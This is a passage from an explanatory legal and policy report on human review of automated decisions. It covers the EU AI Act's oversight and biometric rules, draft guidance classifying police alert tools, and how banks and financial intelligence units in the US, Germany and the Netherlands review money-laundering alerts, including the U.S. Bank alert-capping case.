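The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The exception requires legislation, so a police force cannot decide to use it on its own. The state has most reason to identify people at a distance in these fields, so one provision in national law could remove the second reviewer from most public-sector uses, although the rest of Article 14 would still apply.

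Two further provisions bar police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the output of remote biometric identification. Article 5 of the Act covers live use in public places, which it generally prohibits, with exceptions such as searching for an abducted person. Article 26 covers retrospective searches. The Article 5 bar has applied since 2 February 2025, and the Article 26 bar will apply from 2 December 2027.

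Both are stricter in one respect than Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, because they do not let national law authorise an exception. They are also narrower, since they cover only adverse legal effects, not other significant effects. Neither defines how much a person must contribute before a decision no longer rests "solely" on the output. If an officer clicks "confirm" without looking at the photographs, the decision should still count as resting solely on the output, for the same reasons as under data protection law.

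### What a second reviewer adds

How much the second check helps depends on whether the two reviewers make the same mistakes. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 30% of false matches and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, both confirm a false match in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases. If their errors are correlated, the figure is higher:

P(both wrong) = p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

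Here p is each reviewer's error rate and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. With p = 0.3 and ρ = 0.5, the result is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21 = 19.5%.

The same calculation works for true matches, which both reviewers must confirm before anyone can act. The table applies the rates to 1,000 hypothetical matches, 200 of them true.

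| | One reviewer | Two, independent | Two, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False matches confirmed | 30% | 9% | 19.5% |
| True matches confirmed | 90% | 81% | 85.5% |
| People wrongly confirmed, of 800 | 240 | 72 | 156 |
| People rightly confirmed, of 200 | 180 | 162 | 171 |
| Precision after review | 43% | 69% | 52% |

An independent second reviewer prevents 168 wrong confirmations but also blocks 18 correct ones. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers, these figures halve to 84 and nine, although the second review takes the police the same amount of work.

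Some correlation between the reviewers' errors will remain even if they never speak, because some pairs of faces are hard for everybody. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of the false matches in an easy half of the cases and 50% in a hard half. The average is still 30%, but both now confirm a false match in 13% of cases rather than 9%, even if they judge each pair independently. Other sources of correlation are easier to remove, such as both reviewers seeing the same similarity score before they judge, or the second knowing that the first said yes.

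Hiding the first reviewer's answer from the second takes more time. If the second reviewer sees only the matches that the first confirmed, there are 420 to check instead of 1,000, but the second reviewer can infer that the first said "yes" to each one. A force could disguise this by mixing in some of the rejected matches, which would use up part of the time saved. The recital allows either arrangement.

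Losing 18 true matches out of 200 to the second check may be acceptable when police are looking for people who missed a court date, but much less so when they are looking for someone about to attack a crowd. The exception for disproportionate cases therefore makes sense in emergencies. The lost matches are a weaker argument for exempting all police work, since most operations are less urgent and a wrong confirmation can still lead to an arrest.

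### How the draft guidelines classify alert tools

On 19 May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026). By its own terms, the draft is not binding, and only the CJEU can interpret the Act with authority. The consultation closed in July. According to Legal 500, the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November 2026, so the examples from May had not changed. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, by the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the guidelines by the end of the year.

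The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat Annex III as an exhaustive list of uses. Whether a system is on the list depends on the purpose its provider intends for it, so a provider cannot take it off the list simply by requiring a person to review its output. A listed system can fall outside the high-risk category if, for instance, it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, but never if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their behaviour, reliability or economic situation.

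The table shows how the Act and the draft classify some tools when police use them.

| Tool | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Remote face identification | Yes | It identifies people from biometric data |
| Domestic violence risk assessment | Yes | It profiles a possible victim |
| Flagging social media users as possible extremists | Yes | It profiles the users |
| Number plate reader | No | It looks for vehicles |
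| Gunshot detection | No | It detects sounds |
| Weapon or suspicious parcel detection | No | It detects objects |
| Detection of running, raised arms or a fighting stance | No | It does not identify the person |
| Screening for child sexual abuse material | No | It sorts material without judging its reliability as evidence |
| Detection of suspicious transaction patterns | Usually not | It analyses transactions, unless it also assesses personal characteristics |

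A number plate reader that compares plates with a list of stolen cars is outside the high-risk category. The Commission concedes, however, that plate data can create a risk of excessive surveillance later, for example if police use them to reconstruct a person's journeys. The draft also assesses connected components as one system if their joint output materially influences a decision about an individual. If the reader sent its data to software that scored drivers by their travel patterns, the combined system would probably be high-risk, because the software would be profiling the drivers.

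**Gunshot, weapon and behaviour detection.** Excluding software that looks for a fighting stance is harder to defend than excluding gunshot detectors, which analyse sound, or weapon detectors, which look for an object. Video of a recognisable person is personal data, and analysing someone's behaviour is one of the standard examples of profiling in EU law. The draft excludes this software on the ground that it does not identify anyone, but a system can evaluate a person's behaviour without knowing their name. If the software also infers emotions such as anger, the draft classifies it as emotion recognition, which is high-risk.

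**Abuse-material screening.** The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* page gives the example of software that sorts abuse material for police into new images, known images and deepfakes. This software falls outside the high-risk category for evaluating evidence because it only helps investigators decide what to look at first. Software that checks whether an image collected as evidence is a deepfake is high-risk, even if it uses the same model, because its intended purpose is different. The Commission adds that a screening tool may still be high-risk under another category, such as the one for assessing who might become a victim of crime.

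Software that detects patterns suggesting money laundering is not high-risk, even if police can link the transactions to personal profiles. A system that combines transaction data with personal data in a way that lets it build individual profiles is the borderline case. The draft gives names and account numbers as examples of personal data, which is confusing because a transaction record normally contains an account number. The next sentence of the draft gives a more workable test, under which the system is high-risk if it "assesses such personal characteristics".

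Under that test, a rule that flags the café owner's three cash deposits because each is just below $10,000 assesses only the transactions. Police software that also used his age, nationality and family connections to give him a risk score would be profiling him. A model that compares his deposits with his own past behaviour is harder to classify. The draft counts "behavioural" transaction data, such as the frequency of payments, as data about transactions. But the definition of profiling includes evaluating a person's behaviour and economic situation, and a long record of payments reveals a good deal about both.

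### Banks' own monitoring and the fraud exemption

The transaction example belongs to the Act's law enforcement category, which covers systems intended for use by law enforcement authorities or on their behalf. In the draft, "on their behalf" includes private companies to which a public authority has outsourced its work. A bank that monitors its own customers is carrying out its own legal duty, so its system probably falls outside this category, even though the bank's reports may reach the police. On that reading, the borderline test for profiling does not apply to banks, and a bank could give every customer a detailed personal risk score for money laundering without the system becoming high-risk on that ground.

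The Act's exemption for software that detects financial fraud applies to the entry on creditworthiness, which makes a system high-risk if it evaluates whether people are likely to repay or gives them a credit score. Anti-money laundering software does not normally assess creditworthiness, so it falls outside that entry even without the exemption. The exemption might not cover it anyway, since a person can launder the proceeds of drug sales without defrauding anyone.

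The classification could change if a bank used its alerts for another purpose. If it fed them into a credit score, the combined system would evaluate creditworthiness and would probably be high-risk. Closing an account in response to an alert is different because the bank need not assess whether the customer can repay.

The same alert can therefore pass through several organisations without Article 14 applying. The café owner's bank flags his deposits with software outside the Act's list, and an FIU analyses the report with tools that the preamble also excludes when the work is administrative. Police may then search for related payments with a pattern detector that is outside the list unless it profiles him. Anti-money laundering law still requires people to make some of these decisions, but the AI Act does not require providers to design the software so that those people can oversee it.

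### Whether the list is too narrow

The Commission's main argument for a short list is proportionality. High-risk status brings many duties besides human oversight, including risk management, technical documentation and a conformity assessment before the system goes on the market. A supplier of gunshot detectors would have to meet all of them even if the only concern was how officers respond to an alert. According to the draft, an exhaustive list keeps the burden off most AI systems in the areas concerned.

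Some alerts are also easy to check. An officer can compare a photograph of a number plate with the software's reading in a few seconds, and an analyst can look at an image to see whether it shows abuse. Other laws still apply, including the limits on solely automated decisions, and data protection authorities can investigate how a force uses plate data.

However, data protection law only partly fills the gap. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive restricts solely automated decisions, in which no person takes a meaningful part. Suppose a gunshot detector mistakes a firework for a shot, and officers arrive expecting an armed suspect and detain the first man they see. The officers decided to detain him, so the decision was probably not solely automated. The detector is also not high-risk under the AI Act, so neither Article 11 nor the Act's oversight duty requires anyone to check whether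 the officers knew how often the detector was wrong. The Act's AI literacy duty applies to all AI systems, but it only requires the force to take measures to support its staff's knowledge, not to guarantee any particular level.

The draft's reasoning also gives weak support for excluding some of these tools. According to the draft, the listed uses mainly concern systems that police apply directly to people or that can materially influence decisions. An alert that sends armed officers to a street corner clearly influences a decision. The draft also justifies treating law enforcement specially by citing the imbalance of power between police and the public, which is the same whether a face or a sound triggered the alert.

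These objections are stronger for some tools than for others. A plate reader's output is easy to verify, although a correct reading does not help if the list still shows a recovered car as stolen. Software that flags suspicious behaviour or gives bank customers a personal risk score is harder to check, because reviewers can't compare the result against a single photograph. Both kinds of software also evaluate what people do, which is why the Act singles out profiling elsewhere. The case for an oversight duty is therefore strongest for these two.

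The Commission could clarify in the final guidelines that behaviour detection can amount to profiling, but it could not use them to add banks' monitoring, because the list of high-risk uses in Annex III is exhaustive. The Act allows the Commission to add uses to that list through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, if they fall within one of the eight areas already listed and pose at least as much risk as the existing entries. Any use added this way would be subject to all the high-risk requirements, so applying only the oversight duty to banks or gunshot detectors would require new legislation.

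## Who reviews money laundering alerts in banks

The AI Act leaves most banks' monitoring software off its high-risk list, so anti-money laundering law and the banks' own procedures largely determine who reviews an alert and what that person may do with it. A new EU regulation requires "meaningful human intervention" in some decisions about customers, but not in decisions to close an alert or report a customer to the authorities.

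### Who may close and who may report

First-level analysts can usually close an alert alone, and second-level investigators can often close the ones escalated to them. The reporting officer, whom EU law calls the compliance officer, normally makes the final decision on a report. Large banks also employ quality checkers, who reread a sample of finished cases and can send them back. In a small payment firm, one or two people may do all of these jobs.

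Closing an alert therefore takes fewer people than reporting one. A single analyst can close the café owner's alert in ten minutes, but a report on him passes through an analyst, an investigator and the officer. Quality checks can make up for this only if the sample includes closed alerts. Checkers who read only reported cases will find badly written reports but miss alerts that were closed when they should have been reported.

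Once a case reaches the investigators, however, the incentives favour reporting it. Under the new EU regulation, neither the bank nor its staff is liable for a report made in good faith, even if no crime took place, but a missed report can lead to a fine. *Gevolgen groot, opbrengsten onbekend*, a study by the Dutch national audit office (Algemene Rekenkamer), analysed 1,015 reports that eight banks filed in 2023. Because the reports are a state secret, the study presents fictional ones modelled on them. In one that illustrates these incentives, a customer pays in €19,000 in cash over ten deposits and says the money came from wedding guests. The bank accepts that such gifts are common in his culture, but reports him anyway because it cannot rule out money laundering.

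Dutch law currently requires banks to report "unusual" transactions, which is a lower bar than suspicion. From 10 July 2027, the new EU regulation will require a report when a bank knows, suspects or has reasonable grounds to suspect that money comes from crime. Being unable to rule out laundering probably doesn't meet that test. Reviewers who apply it strictly should therefore close some of the cases that Dutch banks now report.

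### Workloads and reporting rates

The same audit office, the Netherlands Court of Audit (2026), found that eight Dutch banks employed the equivalent of 13,000 full-time staff to counter money laundering in 2024. Dutch banks filed more than 530,000 reports that year, up from nearly 250,000 in 2020. The banks estimated their compliance costs at about €1.6 billion, up from €1.16 billion in 2021.

Even if those eight banks had filed every report, each full-time post would account for about 41 a year, or less than one a week. The staff spend the rest of their time on alerts that do not result in a report and on other work, such as checking new customers. The audit office could not establish whether the extra reports helped to catch more launderers, because neither the ministers nor the banking supervisor evaluates the results.

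The share of alerts that lead to a report can't be calculated from these figures, which cover only reports, but it can be calculated from an American enforcement case. After regulators found that U.S. Bank had been suppressing alerts, the bank re-examined several past periods. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2018), this produced 24,179 additional alerts and 2,121 reports, or about one report for every 11 alerts. This rate may be unusually high, because the bank was searching periods in which it already knew it had missed suspicious activity.

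A bank can raise this rate by generating only the alerts most likely to lead to reports, so a high rate is not necessarily a good sign. In another case, FinCEN found that a bank's compliance officer had reduced the number of alerts that analysts reviewed without enough risk-based justification. Compliance Services Group, a consultancy, reports that the bank's analysts reviewed an average of 100 alerts a day. If each analyst handled that many, they would have less than five minutes per alert in an eight-hour day.

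### U.S. Bank: alerts capped to match the staff

U.S. Bank, the fifth-largest in the United States when the government sued it in 2018, monitored transactions from 2004 to 2014 with a commercial system called SearchSpace. One of the system's tools scored transactions each month by how unusual they were for the customer, and another applied 22 rules. The bank capped the number of alerts instead of investigating everything above a certain score. According to the Justice Department, the bank lowered the scoring tool's monthly cap from 1,500 alerts in 2004 to 500 by 2009, even as it grew. It also capped alerts from the six rules that produced the most.

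If suspicious activity doubles in a month, a threshold produces roughly twice as many alerts, while a cap produces the same number. An account with a high score could therefore raise no alert simply because other accounts scored higher that month. After an account triggered an alert, the bank's rule-based tool also could not issue another for 90 days, even if the first alert had led to a report.

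FinCEN's *Assessment of Civil Money Penalty* (2018) concluded that the bank kept the caps because they let it employ fewer people. For much of the period, the bank had only 25 to 30 investigators. An employee wrote in notes that the number of alerts depended increasingly on staffing levels and called this "a risk item".

From 2007, the bank tested how much suspicious activity its rule-based tool missed. Staff sampled cases just below the tool's cut-off, investigated them as if they were alerts, and counted how many led to a suspicious activity report. A consultant carried out similar tests in 2014.

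| Test | Cases examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's own tests, year to November 2011 | Sample just below the caps on the rules | 50% led to a report on average (FinCEN); averages of 30% to 80% (Justice Department) |
| Consultant, rule-based tool | 68 accounts below the 2013 limits | 26 productive or potentially productive (38%) |
| Consultant, scoring tool | 97 accounts below the cut-off | 21 productive or potentially productive (21.7%) |
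| Effect of the 90-day rule in 2013 | Three rules | About 6,888 productive alerts suppressed (FinCEN); up to 6,000 (Justice Department) |

"Productive or potentially productive" meant that the consultant could find no reasonable explanation for the activity, which is a weaker finding than a decision to report. The samples were also small. If the consultant drew them at random, the true shares could plausibly range from 28% to 50% for the rules and 15% to 31% for the scoring tool.

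The results still show that the caps were far too low. A bank has to limit how many alerts it reviews, and a sensible limit is the point where the next alert is no longer worth an investigator's time. At U.S. Bank, about half the sampled cases just beyond the cut-off for the rules led to a report. That share would have fallen further down the list. The consultant estimated that raising the scoring tool's monthly limit from 500 to 1,000 would have led to another 561 reports between April 2006 and December 2008. The higher limit would have added at most 16,500 alerts, so at least 3.4% of them would have led to reports.

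The bank stopped the tests in April 2012 and left the caps in place. FinCEN concluded that the bank stopped testing because the tests kept revealing the problem. The following year, the chief compliance officer deleted references to the caps from a presentation for the chief executive.

Referrals from branch staff, which are supposed to catch what software misses, failed as well. The bank let non-customers send money through Western Union at its branches, but its monitoring system did not cover those transfers. Branch employees filled in forms about transfers that worried them, but the anti-money laundering department did not investigate the forms until June 2013. The consultant estimated that the bank had failed to file about 77 reports as a result.

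FinCEN imposed a $185 million penalty. S&P's Brian Cheung put the parent company's total fine at $613 million. Banking Dive reported that FinCEN later fined Michael LaFontaine, the bank's former chief operational risk officer, $450,000. According to FinCEN, regulators and his own subordinates had warned him that capping alerts was dangerous.

### What American regulators expected of the bank

The rules that U.S. Bank broke require a bank's anti-money laundering programme to include internal controls, independent testing, a person responsible for daily compliance, and staff training. FinCEN's decision shows that, under these rules, a bank must base the number of alerts on its risks and then employ enough people to review them. The person responsible for compliance must also have the authority, resources and time to do the job.

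The people who test the software must also be independent of those who run it. In 2008 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, found that U.S. Bank had not validated SearchSpace as OCC guidance required. Two years later, the OCC found that the employee who had since validated it was not independent, because his main job involved running the system. The manager responsible for SearchSpace then wrote the validations himself and had a colleague sign them. According to the Justice Department, the colleague only read the documents and confirmed that they made sense.

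In its lawsuit, the government asked that U.S. Bank report on its staffing and testing at annual meetings for two years. The testing was to cover how the bank generated, investigated and disposed of alerts, so it included the reviewers' work as well as the software. Testing the software alone would not show whether analysts close the right alerts.

### The decisions that need a person in the EU

EU law approaches the question from the other end, by listing decisions that a bank may not leave to software. Paragraph 5 of the European Union's *Article 76 Processing of personal data* (2024) allows banks and other obliged entities to take decisions by automated means, including AI. But it requires "meaningful human intervention" in any decision:

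- to start, refuse or maintain a business relationship with a customer;
- to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction, meaning one outside a continuing relationship;
- to increase or decrease the extent of the due diligence checks on a customer.

The list includes decisions in the customer's favour, so a bank that let software open accounts without any human involvement would apparently breach the rule.

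Human review is meant to ensure that a decision is appropriate as well as accurate. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, a law firm's guide, describes a Slovenian bank that refused to open a basic account for a man it had correctly matched to a US sanctions list. In 2025 an Advocate General, whose opinions do not bind the CJEU, criticised the bank for relying on the match alone, because nothing indicated that opening the account would break local anti-money laundering rules. Confirming the man's identity would therefore not have been enough to make the decision appropriate.

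Article 76(5) sets two more conditions. The software may use only data that the bank obtained under the regulation's chapter on customer due diligence. The customer may obtain an explanation of the decision and challenge it, except in relation to a suspicious transaction report.

The list in Article 76(5) omits some decisions with serious effects. For example, it does not require a person to take part in the decision if software blocks the café owner's payment to a supplier, because the payment is part of an existing relationship and so is not an "occasional transaction". Article 22 of the GDPR may still protect him if the block affects him significantly.

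### Whether closing an alert is on the list

The more natural reading is that a bank decides to "maintain" a customer relationship only when it has considered ending it. Closing an alert could also be called such a decision because it leaves the account open, but by that reasoning banks would need human intervention every time software looked at a payment and found nothing wrong.

It is harder to argue that suppressing alerts falls outside the list. Monitoring a customer's transactions is one of the due diligence measures, so software that stops issuing alerts about a customer arguably decreases the extent of those measures. U.S. Bank's 90-day rule suppressed alerts about customers who had just attracted attention. A bank could reply that it had made one general decision about its system, approved by a person, rather than a separate decision about each customer. That reply would be weaker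 if the software selected which customers to monitor less.

Article 76(5) does not seem to require a person to be involved when a bank routinely closes an alert and nothing changes for the customer. If the alert leads the bank to check the customer more closely or consider closing the account, a person must take a meaningful part in that decision.

### What the reporting rules add

The list does not mention reports either. Article 69 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) requires the compliance officer to "transmit" them to the FIU. An officer who forwarded a batch of reports prepared by software, without deciding whether each should be sent, might comply with the wording, but every report must at least go through a named official. The article has no similar requirement for an alert that the bank decides not to report.

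Article 69 indirectly limits the automated closure of alerts in two ways. First, a bank must report when it has "reasonable grounds to suspect" a crime. This test is objective, so a bank can break the rule even if no employee saw the alert. Second, the bank must assess transactions against any relevant fact it knows. Suppose a branch employee has noted that a café closed last month, but the software has only payment data. The software might close an alert about new cash deposits because they match the café's past takings, even though the employee's note gives the bank good reason to be suspicious.

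Suspicion also affects the customer immediately, because Article 71 requires the bank to hold back a transaction it suspects until it has filed a report and followed any instructions from the FIU. If no instructions arrive within three working days, the bank may carry out the transaction after assessing the risk. This delay strengthens the argument that a report can significantly affect a person under data protection law, even if the FIU never opens a case.

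The customer may struggle to challenge the bank's decision. Article 73 forbids the bank to reveal that it has filed a report, or even that it has been assessing the customer's transactions. Article 76(5) gives the customer a right to an explanation, with an exception only for reports. If a bank assesses a customer, files no report and then closes the account, the customer has a right to an explanation, but the bank may not mention the assessment that led to the closure, and neither article resolves this conflict.

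The regulation is stricter when banks exchange information. Banks in an information-sharing partnership may share the output of AI or other algorithms only if the process was "subject to adequate human oversight". The regulation sets no such express condition for closing an alert internally. A bank that receives shared information must assess it before using it to decide on a business relationship or an occasional transaction.

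### The draft rule on automated closure

The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) is preparing guidance that deals directly with closures. It published a draft on 3 June 2026, according to its *Consultation on the draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring of a business relationship* (2026), and took comments until 3 September. The final version is expected in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to a summary by the law firm CMS, *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

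The draft would let banks close alerts automatically, but only in cases that, "following automated analysis", show no suspicious or unusual transactions and no other material signs of money laundering or terrorist financing. Banks would also have to assess alerts without undue delay, deal with the riskiest first, and test their monitoring regularly. The software vendor Zyphe quotes the draft as requiring "effective human oversight, where needed" for AI tools.

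This rule on closures is partly circular, because the software's own analysis determines whether a case is safe to close. When the software misses a sign of laundering, the closure will still appear to meet the condition, so the protection depends on the testing. CMS lists past escalations and reports among the evidence a bank should use to review its monitoring, but neither contains the cases the software wrongly closed. To find those, the bank needs people to re-examine a sample of closures, as U.S. Bank did with cases below its caps until 2012.

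Financial firms and privacy campaigners want to change AMLA's draft guidelines in opposite directions. The Electronic Money Association, a trade body for payment companies, supports AI tools in its *EMA response to Consultation Paper on the Draft Guidelines on ongoing monitoring* (2026), but asks AMLA to confirm that firms need not adopt them. The draft does not require firms to understand every technical detail of a model, but those that buy software must obtain enough information to explain and challenge it. The association wants AMLA to state that this information does not include source code, model parameters or training data.

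To challenge an alert, an analyst needs to know which transactions triggered it, what the software compared them with and where it tends to make mistakes. The analyst doesn't need the source code, but the bank may need to know what the training data contained to judge whether the model suits its own customers. A description from the vendor might be enough, provided the bank also tests the model on its own cases.

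The Dutch foundation Privacy First (2026) wants AMLA to prohibit automated risk profiling. It argues that the tools are immature and discriminatory, and that private companies, especially small ones, lack the skills to investigate crime. The Netherlands Court of Audit found some support for the concern about discrimination. Of the 217 reports of suspected money laundering it examined, 61.8% concerned people with foreign-sounding surnames, well above their share of the population. The auditors could not explain the difference and noted that it need not be discrimination. For example, labour migrants may more often be victims of exploitation.

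The finding does not show that software caused the imbalance, because bank staff also took part in the process that led to these reports, and the audit did not separate their effect from that of the alerts. A ban on profiling would remove one possible cause, but biased reviewers could produce the same pattern from neutral alerts. To distinguish between these causes, a bank would have to compare the surnames in its alerts with those in the cases its staff closed and the cases they reported.

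### How automation moves the reviewer

Banks can automate alert handling at several points, each of which reduces the reviewer's role in the decision. Suppression acts earliest, preventing an alert from reaching the queue. Automated closure leaves a record of the alert, so a person can check it later. Nobody decides on the individual alert in either case, so there is no human in the loop for it.

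According to the Electronic Money Association, most payment companies check transactions mainly after carrying them out, to avoid delaying legitimate payments while staff investigate alerts. The reviewer can then decide freely whether to report the customer, but can no longer stop the payment.

Language-model agents, programs that use a chatbot-style model to carry out a series of steps, can automate the investigation itself. For the café owner's alert, an agent might collect his payment history, find the festival stall on a website and draft a note explaining the deposits. If an analyst then reads the evidence and decides, she is still in the loop. But the agent selected the documents she sees, and a well-written note gives her little reason to look for others. To check the note properly, she needs access to the original records and enough time to search them. If the agent also closes the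 alert and she reads only a sample of closed alerts, she is on the loop at most.

It is unclear whether AMLA's draft would allow the agent to close this alert. Three cash deposits just below a reporting limit are unusual, even if a festival explains them. A person must close the case if "unusual" describes the transactions themselves, but the agent may close it if the word describes what remains unexplained after the automated analysis. The second reading would let banks automate much of what first-level analysts do now, so the final guidelines should specify which reading applies.

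Article 76(5) sets a stricter rule for the next step. An agent may recommend that the bank close the café owner's account, but a person must take a meaningful part in the decision. An analyst who approves such recommendations without examining them would probably not meet this requirement, for the same reasons that a token review fails under data protection law.

European supervisors have mostly accepted these tools while criticising how banks use them. According to Mason Hayes & Curran, the European Banking Authority reported in July 2025 that more than half of the serious compliance failures in its database involved improper use of compliance technology. The authority blamed a lack of expertise and oversight. The figure covers only known failures, so it doesn't measure how often the technology fails. In *The Role of Technology in Enhancing Financial Crime Prevention*, written for Malta's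 financial supervisor, Matthew Scicluna (2026) says that AI can reduce false alerts, but that firms must understand its limits and keep meaningful human oversight.

Regulators have fined banks both for failing to generate alerts and for handling them poorly. In November 2024, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Metro Bank £16.7 million, partly because its system had failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions worth over £51 billion. Better reviewers could not have caught problems in those transactions, because unmonitored transactions produce no alerts. In August 2025, the Dutch central bank fined the online bank bunq €2.6 million, partly for following up alerts poorly between January 2021 and May 2022. Bunq has reportedly objected, pointing to its advanced technology. It had won a court case against the central bank in 2022 over its use of AI for monitoring, but it still had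 to investigate the alerts.

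## Who reviews reports inside financial intelligence units

After a bank reviews a case and sends a suspicious transaction report, the FIU begins its own review. The bank's analyst had one customer to assess, while the FIU receives reports from many banks, can compare them with records that no bank can see, and must decide which ones to pass to investigators.

### What an FIU does with a report

If the bank reports the café owner for his cash deposits, the FIU's software can search earlier reports for his name and account, and rank the new report against that week's others. An analyst who opens it might find that a second bank has reported one of the owner's suppliers for fraud. Neither bank could have made that connection, and it might make a weak suspicion strong enough to pass to the police.

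If an analyst confuses a supplier named in a bank's report with another company of the same name, investigators receive a file that ties an innocent man to a fraud. A report may also go unread if software ranks it too low, and the police may then never learn that the bank was suspicious.

Much of an FIU's value comes from adding names to an investigation. In one German investigation of call-centre fraud, analysts used 110 reports to identify 35 further people and ten shell companies, according to *FIU Annual Report 2025*, a summary of the German FIU's figures on the law blog PayTechLaw. Each of the 35 people was a possible lead, but the FIU could also have accused any of them by mistake.

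FIU Deutschland's *Jahresbericht 2024* describes a report that the FIU first set aside. In February 2024 a bank reported a customer whom the authorities were already investigating for tax evasion. The FIU could add nothing to what they knew, so it did not send the report on. It reopened the case only after a tax office forwarded an anonymous tip in July about a cryptocurrency investment platform, with internal documents and chat logs. Analysts then connected the customer to more than a dozen reports and traced 44 bank accounts and eight crypto exchange accounts to him. The first assessment may have been reasonable on the evidence available in February.

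### Germany's backlog and the 2023 law

Germany moved its FIU into the customs administration in 2017, and the number of reports then multiplied. From 2020 the FIU focused on money laundering and terrorist financing, while police and prosecutors expected it to search every report for any kind of crime. Members of parliament later asked about a backlog of 100,963 reports that had built up between January 2020 and September 2022. The federal government classified its answer on how the backlog had developed.

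Prosecutors also opened criminal investigations connected with the FIU's selective approach. The German government (Bundesregierung) proposed a legal basis for that approach in its bill *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023), and argued that staff should not regularly risk prosecution for doing their jobs. An analyst who fears prosecution for setting a report aside has a strong reason to forward it, whatever its merits. The detectives' association BDK (2023) rejected an earlier draft, arguing that the finance ministry had misread the causes of the FIU's problems.

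Parliament passed an amended version in October 2023. Under the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Stärkung der risikobasierten Arbeitsweise der Zentralstelle für Finanztransaktionsuntersuchungen* (2023):

- the FIU may use software to assess risk and pick out relevant reports;
- an official must initiate each transmission of a case to prosecutors;
- the FIU must regularly test whether the software achieves its purpose, including with a random selection;
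- the FIU may not use systems that can independently make statements about how dangerous a person is.

A person must act before the FIU refers a case to prosecutors (a human in the loop), but the law does not require anyone to read a report that the software ranks low. For everything other than referrals, a person at most oversees the software (a human on the loop). Banks also make it easier to close an alert than to report it, but a bank analyst at least opens the alert.

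The rule about referrals also has a gap, because as worded it requires an official only when the FIU transmits information. For offences other than money laundering and terrorist financing, the FIU may instead let investigators retrieve the information automatically. In urgent cases where a bank is holding back a payment, the FIU may send some on after a simplified analysis.

The random selection is the main protection against missed cases, but the law sets no sample size. Suppose the software sets aside 200,000 reports a year and 1% of them should have been referred. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of these. From that, the FIU could estimate that it had missed between about 1,100 and 3,700 cases, which is imprecise but good enough to show whether the filter needs changing. Reviewing the sample at an hour per report would take one person more than half a year. In its bill,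 the government estimated the yearly staff cost of checking and adjusting the filter at about €75,000, which is probably enough for one post.

Outsiders can't easily judge how well this works. The FIU sets the filter's criteria in consultation with law enforcement and the intelligence services, and must keep the details secret if publishing them could harm their work. The secrecy is sensible up to a point, because launderers who knew the criteria could avoid them. The federal data protection commissioner must inspect the FIU's data processing at least every two years. The finance ministry must also brief a parliamentary body at least every six months, but its members must keep what they learn secret.

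### More reports, fewer referrals

The FIU evaluated its filter criteria in May 2024. PayTechLaw sets out the FIU's published figures for 2025, which show how its work changed in the year after the evaluation.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 265,708 | 374,693 |
| Analysis reports sent to other authorities | 87,731 | 67,024 |
| Analysis reports per 100 reports received | 33 | 18 |
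| Cases in which the FIU temporarily stopped transactions | 50 | 106 |

One analysis report can combine several reports from banks, so the third row is not the share of reports that the FIU forwarded. The fall is still large, and the FIU attributes it to a refined risk-based approach, in which analysts spend more time on fewer, riskier cases. But the figures could be the same if analysts could not keep up. Results from the random selection would help distinguish these explanations, but PayTechLaw found no information in the annual report on structural misjudgements, delays or capacity limits.

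Feedback from prosecutors is also inconclusive. Prosecutors sent the FIU 41,743 notifications in 2025, of which only 1,669 (4%) concerned judgments, penalty orders, other court decisions or indictments. Nearly all the rest were notices that prosecutors had dropped the case. The FIU responds that its information often helps investigations into the underlying crime, such as the fraud that produced the money. Prosecutors can only comment on what the FIU sent them, so their feedback cannot reveal cases it missed.

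### The Netherlands: sorting three million transactions

Dutch businesses report "unusual" transactions, and the FIU decides which of these are suspicious. FIU-the Netherlands' *2025 Annual review* (2026) states that the unit received more than 3 million reports in 2025 and declared 92,043 transactions suspicious. At the end of the year, its operational staff filled 114 full-time posts. If they had all done nothing but read reports, each would have had about 120 to read every working day. Most reports must therefore wait in the database until a search or a match brings them up.

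The review breaks the suspicious transactions down by how they came to the FIU's attention:

| Route | Transactions | Case files |
|---|---|---|
| Match with people already under investigation | 47,047 | 12,143 |
| The FIU's own investigations | 37,545 | 2,537 |
| Requests from investigators | 7,451 | 388 |

About half of the transactions, and four in five of the files, thus concerned people whom investigators already suspected. Matching uses a large database efficiently and can reveal accounts that investigators did not know about, but it cannot find a launderer whom nobody suspects yet. In its description of these matches, the FIU doesn't explain whether software makes them alone, or who checks that the person in the report is the suspect and not a namesake.

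The FIU's own investigations are better suited to finding new suspects, but they produced 15% fewer files than in 2024. The FIU attributes the drop partly to the departure of experienced investigators and the time needed to train new ones. Testing new analytical tools also took up staff time, so automation can at first reduce the capacity for human review.

The figures also show how much FIU analysts depend on the banks' reviewers. About 60% of the reports were filed because a transaction met a fixed criterion, such as a credit card payment above €15,000. The other 40% were filed because someone at the reporting business suspected a crime and explained why, and these reports accounted for about 87% of the transactions the FIU declared suspicious. A report with a written suspicion was therefore roughly ten times as likely to end up in a case file as one triggered by a fixed criterion. The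 ratio is approximate because some of the transactions may have been reported in earlier years.

Other FIUs face similar growth. Lithuania's Financial Crime Investigation Service received more than 102,000 reports in 2025, almost 25% more than the year before, according to its *Money laundering prevention* (2026).

### What the standards ask of FIU analysts

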